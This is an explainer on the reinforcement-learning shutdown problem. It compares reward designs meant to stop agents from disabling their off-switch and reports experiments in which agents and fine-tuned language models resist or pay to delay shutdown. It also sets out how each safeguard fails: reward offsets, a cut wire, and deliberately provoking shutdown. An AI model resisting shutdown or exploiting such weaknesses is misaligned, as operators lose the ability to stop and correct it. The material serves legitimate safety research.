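A learning algorithm moves its value estimate toward a target. Treating an ending as a truncation changes that target from r to r + γv̂(s′), where r is the last reward and v̂(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Pardo and colleagues recommend this correction, *partial-episode bootstrapping*, for any ending that does not come from the task, which would include an operator's stop. In the example, the target after a stop rises from 1 to 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Working first is then worth 100 whether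 or not the operator presses the button, and disabling the button is worth 99, so the agent works.

An agent trained this way plans as if the cut-off did not exist. In one of Pardo and colleagues' grid worlds, episodes lasted three steps and two goals gave rewards of 50 and 20. The standard agent always headed for the closer goal, while the agent with the corrected target headed for the one with the larger reward.

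This design still works when the reward has an unknown offset, because the offset adds 100c to both options and leaves the difference between them at 1. But the correction only affects endings that the training program labels as cut-offs. If success still ends the episode with a value of zero, a large enough offset will keep the agent from finishing. The value estimate also has to be accurate in the states where stops happen, which is difficult if operators nearly always intervene there, because the agent rarely sees what would have followed.

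### Compensating the agent for a stop

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, puts a similar amount into the reward itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe an agent that switches from one reward function, R, to another, R′. At the switch it receives a one-off payment of

C = V\*(R) − V(R′).

V\*(R) is the most reward the agent could have expected by continuing under R, and V(R′) is the reward it expects under R′. The compensating reward offsets whatever the agent would lose or gain from the switch, so its best policy before the switch is provably the one that is best for R alone.

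Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. With a reward for both jobs, the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns an expected 0.99 per visitor instead of about 0.50. The compensating reward cancels the gain from the extra drinks, so the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. In the button example, a stopped agent earns nothing more, so V(R′) is 0 and the compensating reward is 100. Working and disabling are again worth 100 and 99.

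Whether an unknown offset defeats this design depends on how the designer sets the compensating reward. If it is V\*(R) computed from the same learned reward, it already includes the offset and the agent stays indifferent. If the designer fixes it at 100 in advance, an offset above about 0.02 makes disabling the button the better choice, and an offset below about −0.02 makes it worthwhile to spend a step pressing the button. Even without an offset, an error of about 2% in the compensating reward or in a bootstrapped value has the same effects.

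Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid such errors by assuming that the agent knows exactly how its environment works. They note that the compensatory reward is unstable, because an agent that could delete it would neither gain nor lose by doing so. They suggest multiplying V(R′) by a number slightly below 1 to make the reward more stable, but this has no effect when the agent stops entirely, because V(R′) is then zero.

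An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect its shutdown button, so it would choose a slightly faster way of working even if that cut the button's wire.

### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) keep the reward unchanged. When an operator presses a button, another policy temporarily chooses the agent's actions, for example to stand still. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best in a world without interruptions. If operators have to shut down a warehouse robot and carry it inside whenever it rains, the robot may learn to stay indoors even when fetching boxes from outside is more important, and so fail this test.

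The result depends on which next action the learning algorithm uses in its target. With Q(s, a) as the estimated return from taking action a in state s, two standard algorithms use

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually took.

Suppose that a stop in the button example makes the agent stand still for 100 steps before it resumes work. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, which is to keep working, so it values working first at 100 and disabling the button at 99. Methods such as Sarsa use what actually happened next, so the value of future work drops from 100 to about 37 after a stop. They value working first at about 69 and learn to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in its target with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

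Their proof for Q-learning assumes bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state. Constant interruptions could prevent that, so a pressed button must sometimes fail to interrupt the agent. The chance that it works can approach 100%, but only slowly, for example as 1 − 1/log t after t steps. At that rate, about one press in 14 still fails after a million steps.

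A permanent shutdown breaks these conditions because the agent can never return to work, so the guarantee applies only to pauses. The guarantee still holds if the reward has an unknown offset, because the task never terminates and the offset raises the value of every option equally. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is otherwise right for the task.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether *policy-search* methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning the value of each action, are as easy to repair. This matters because developers train language models mainly with such methods, including PPO and GRPO. Orseau and Armstrong expect that dropping the interrupted runs from the training data would also introduce a bias, so it is not a safe substitute.

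### Paying less for repeated episode lengths

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed its shutdown, while one trained with A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to resist. Their proposal is meant for methods like A2C. The agent should have preferences between runs of the same length but no preference between runs of different lengths, by which they mean that it chooses between those at random.

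To train such an agent, they have it repeat the same task in a series of runs, without any way to tell which run it is in. The reward for collecting an amount v in run number i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × v/m.

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so each repetition of a length lowers its reward.

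Suppose the agent's run now ends after 10 steps if it leaves the button alone and after 20 if it disables it. Since disabling takes a step, the agent can earn at most 10 or 19. An ordinary reward favours disabling, but dividing by m turns both maximums into 1. With λ = 0.9, the best performance in the third run earns 1.11 if the agent has not chosen that run's length before, 1 if it has chosen it once, and 0.9 if it has chosen it twice.

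Over a series of 64 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 18.8 in total, while one that flips a coin before each run to choose the length earns about 66.9 on average. Either total would halve if the agent collected only half of what is available at each length, so the agent still gains by working well. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, every policy with the highest expected return collects as much as possible at each length and chooses all lengths equally often.

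They measure the first property as *usefulness*, the expected share of the available reward that the agent collects at its chosen length. They measure the second as *neutrality*, the entropy in bits of the agent's choice of length. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time.

In their main grid world, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added another four. Agents with an ordinary reward almost always pressed it and collected a coin worth 3. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time, collecting the same coin when they did and a coin worth 2 when they did not. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

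The design requires at least a rough value for m. To test how rough it could be, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and varied the value of one of two coins while keeping the other at 1. With λ = 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agent chose the rarer length at least 11% of the time.

An unknown positive offset will often fall within this tolerance. Suppose a task gives a total reward of 1 whether an episode lasts 10 or 20 steps. An offset of 0.1 per step raises the totals to 2 and 3, and no positive offset can push their ratio past 2. The ratio could become too large if one episode can last 100 times as long as another. A negative offset is more dangerous. At −0.2 per step, the totals become −1 and −3. Multiplying a negative total by a smaller factor brings it closer to zero, so the agent gains by repeating a length and the design fails.

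### From random choices to leaving the button alone

An agent trained this way disables its button half the time when it knows exactly how long each run will last. Thornley and colleagues expect it to behave differently in deployment, where it can usually only change the probability of an early shutdown. They argue that an agent with no preference between lengths should not give anything up to make one more likely, just as someone willing to decide by a coin flip would not pay to bias the coin. They describe this argument as somewhat speculative.

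Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the reward on neural networks. In grid worlds not seen in training, PPO agents trained with it scored 11% higher on usefulness than PPO agents trained with an ordinary reward, and A2C agents scored 18% higher. The agents trained with the ordinary reward did better in the training grids, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random helped prevent overfitting.

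They also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo. The models could keep the default shutdown time or request a longer run, and every option had a guaranteed outcome. To test the coin argument, they used prompts with uncertain outcomes. In one, shutdown has a 60% chance of coming early, and a speech draft scores 4 if it comes early and 9 if it comes late. The model can lower the chance of early shutdown to 30% by giving up one point in either case. This trade raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score at each length, so a neutral agent should decline.

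| | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of choosing the longer run, certain outcomes | 99.5% → 48.7% | 78.9% → 50.2% |
| Probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% → 30% | 42% → 23% |
| Prompts on which paying is the likeliest answer | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

The fall in the second row supports the coin argument, since *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports no training on uncertain outcomes. The probabilities of accepting a lower score to delay shutdown moved well below 50%, so the models did not just become more random. But a model that sampled its answers would still do this in about a quarter of cases. Llama also overgeneralized and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when that improved the score at both lengths, while Qwen did not. These results come from written choices, so they do not show what a model would do with access to a real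 stop mechanism.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality can make an agent achieve much less. The agent chooses the shorter run half the time, however much more the longer one would achieve. The usefulness measure doesn't capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. In the button example, the agent averages 14.5 instead of 19.

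There the loss is intended, since the extra reward came from disabling the button. The objection is stronger when an agent could legitimately ask for more time to finish a job. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They cite a theoretical argument that neutral agents can still be useful when outcomes are uncertain, and plan to test it.

### Making the agent prefer to end

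A designer can also give up neutrality and subtract enough from the reward to make it negative at every step. Martin and colleagues had shown that the resulting agent seeks its own death, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) classifies it as an agent that does not resist shutdown.

If the designer subtracts 2 per step in the button example, each step of work brings −1 and each step spent on the button brings −2. Working first is now worth −50.5, and disabling the button is worth −101. If the agent can press the button itself, it does, because pressing it is worth −2.

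The case for this design as a safeguard is that an agent that gains control of its own shutdown button will use it to stop. The designer does not need accurate value estimates or a correct label for each ending. But an agent that can stop immediately does no work. Proposals such as *Shutdown-seeking AI* therefore make useful work the agent's way of getting shut down, which requires blocking every quicker way.

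Thornley and colleagues warn of one such route, in which an agent misbehaves on purpose so that the operator shuts it down sooner. If one step of misbehaviour made the operator certain to press the button, that step would be worth −2 in the example, far better for the agent than working.

An unknown positive offset can defeat this design. If the learned reward contains an extra 1.5 per step, subtracting 2 leaves +0.5 for each step of work, and the agent goes back to disabling its button. Reward normalisation can also defeat it, by removing the deliberate offset along with the average reward. The designer could subtract more to guard against this, but that also increases what the agent can gain by provoking a shutdown.
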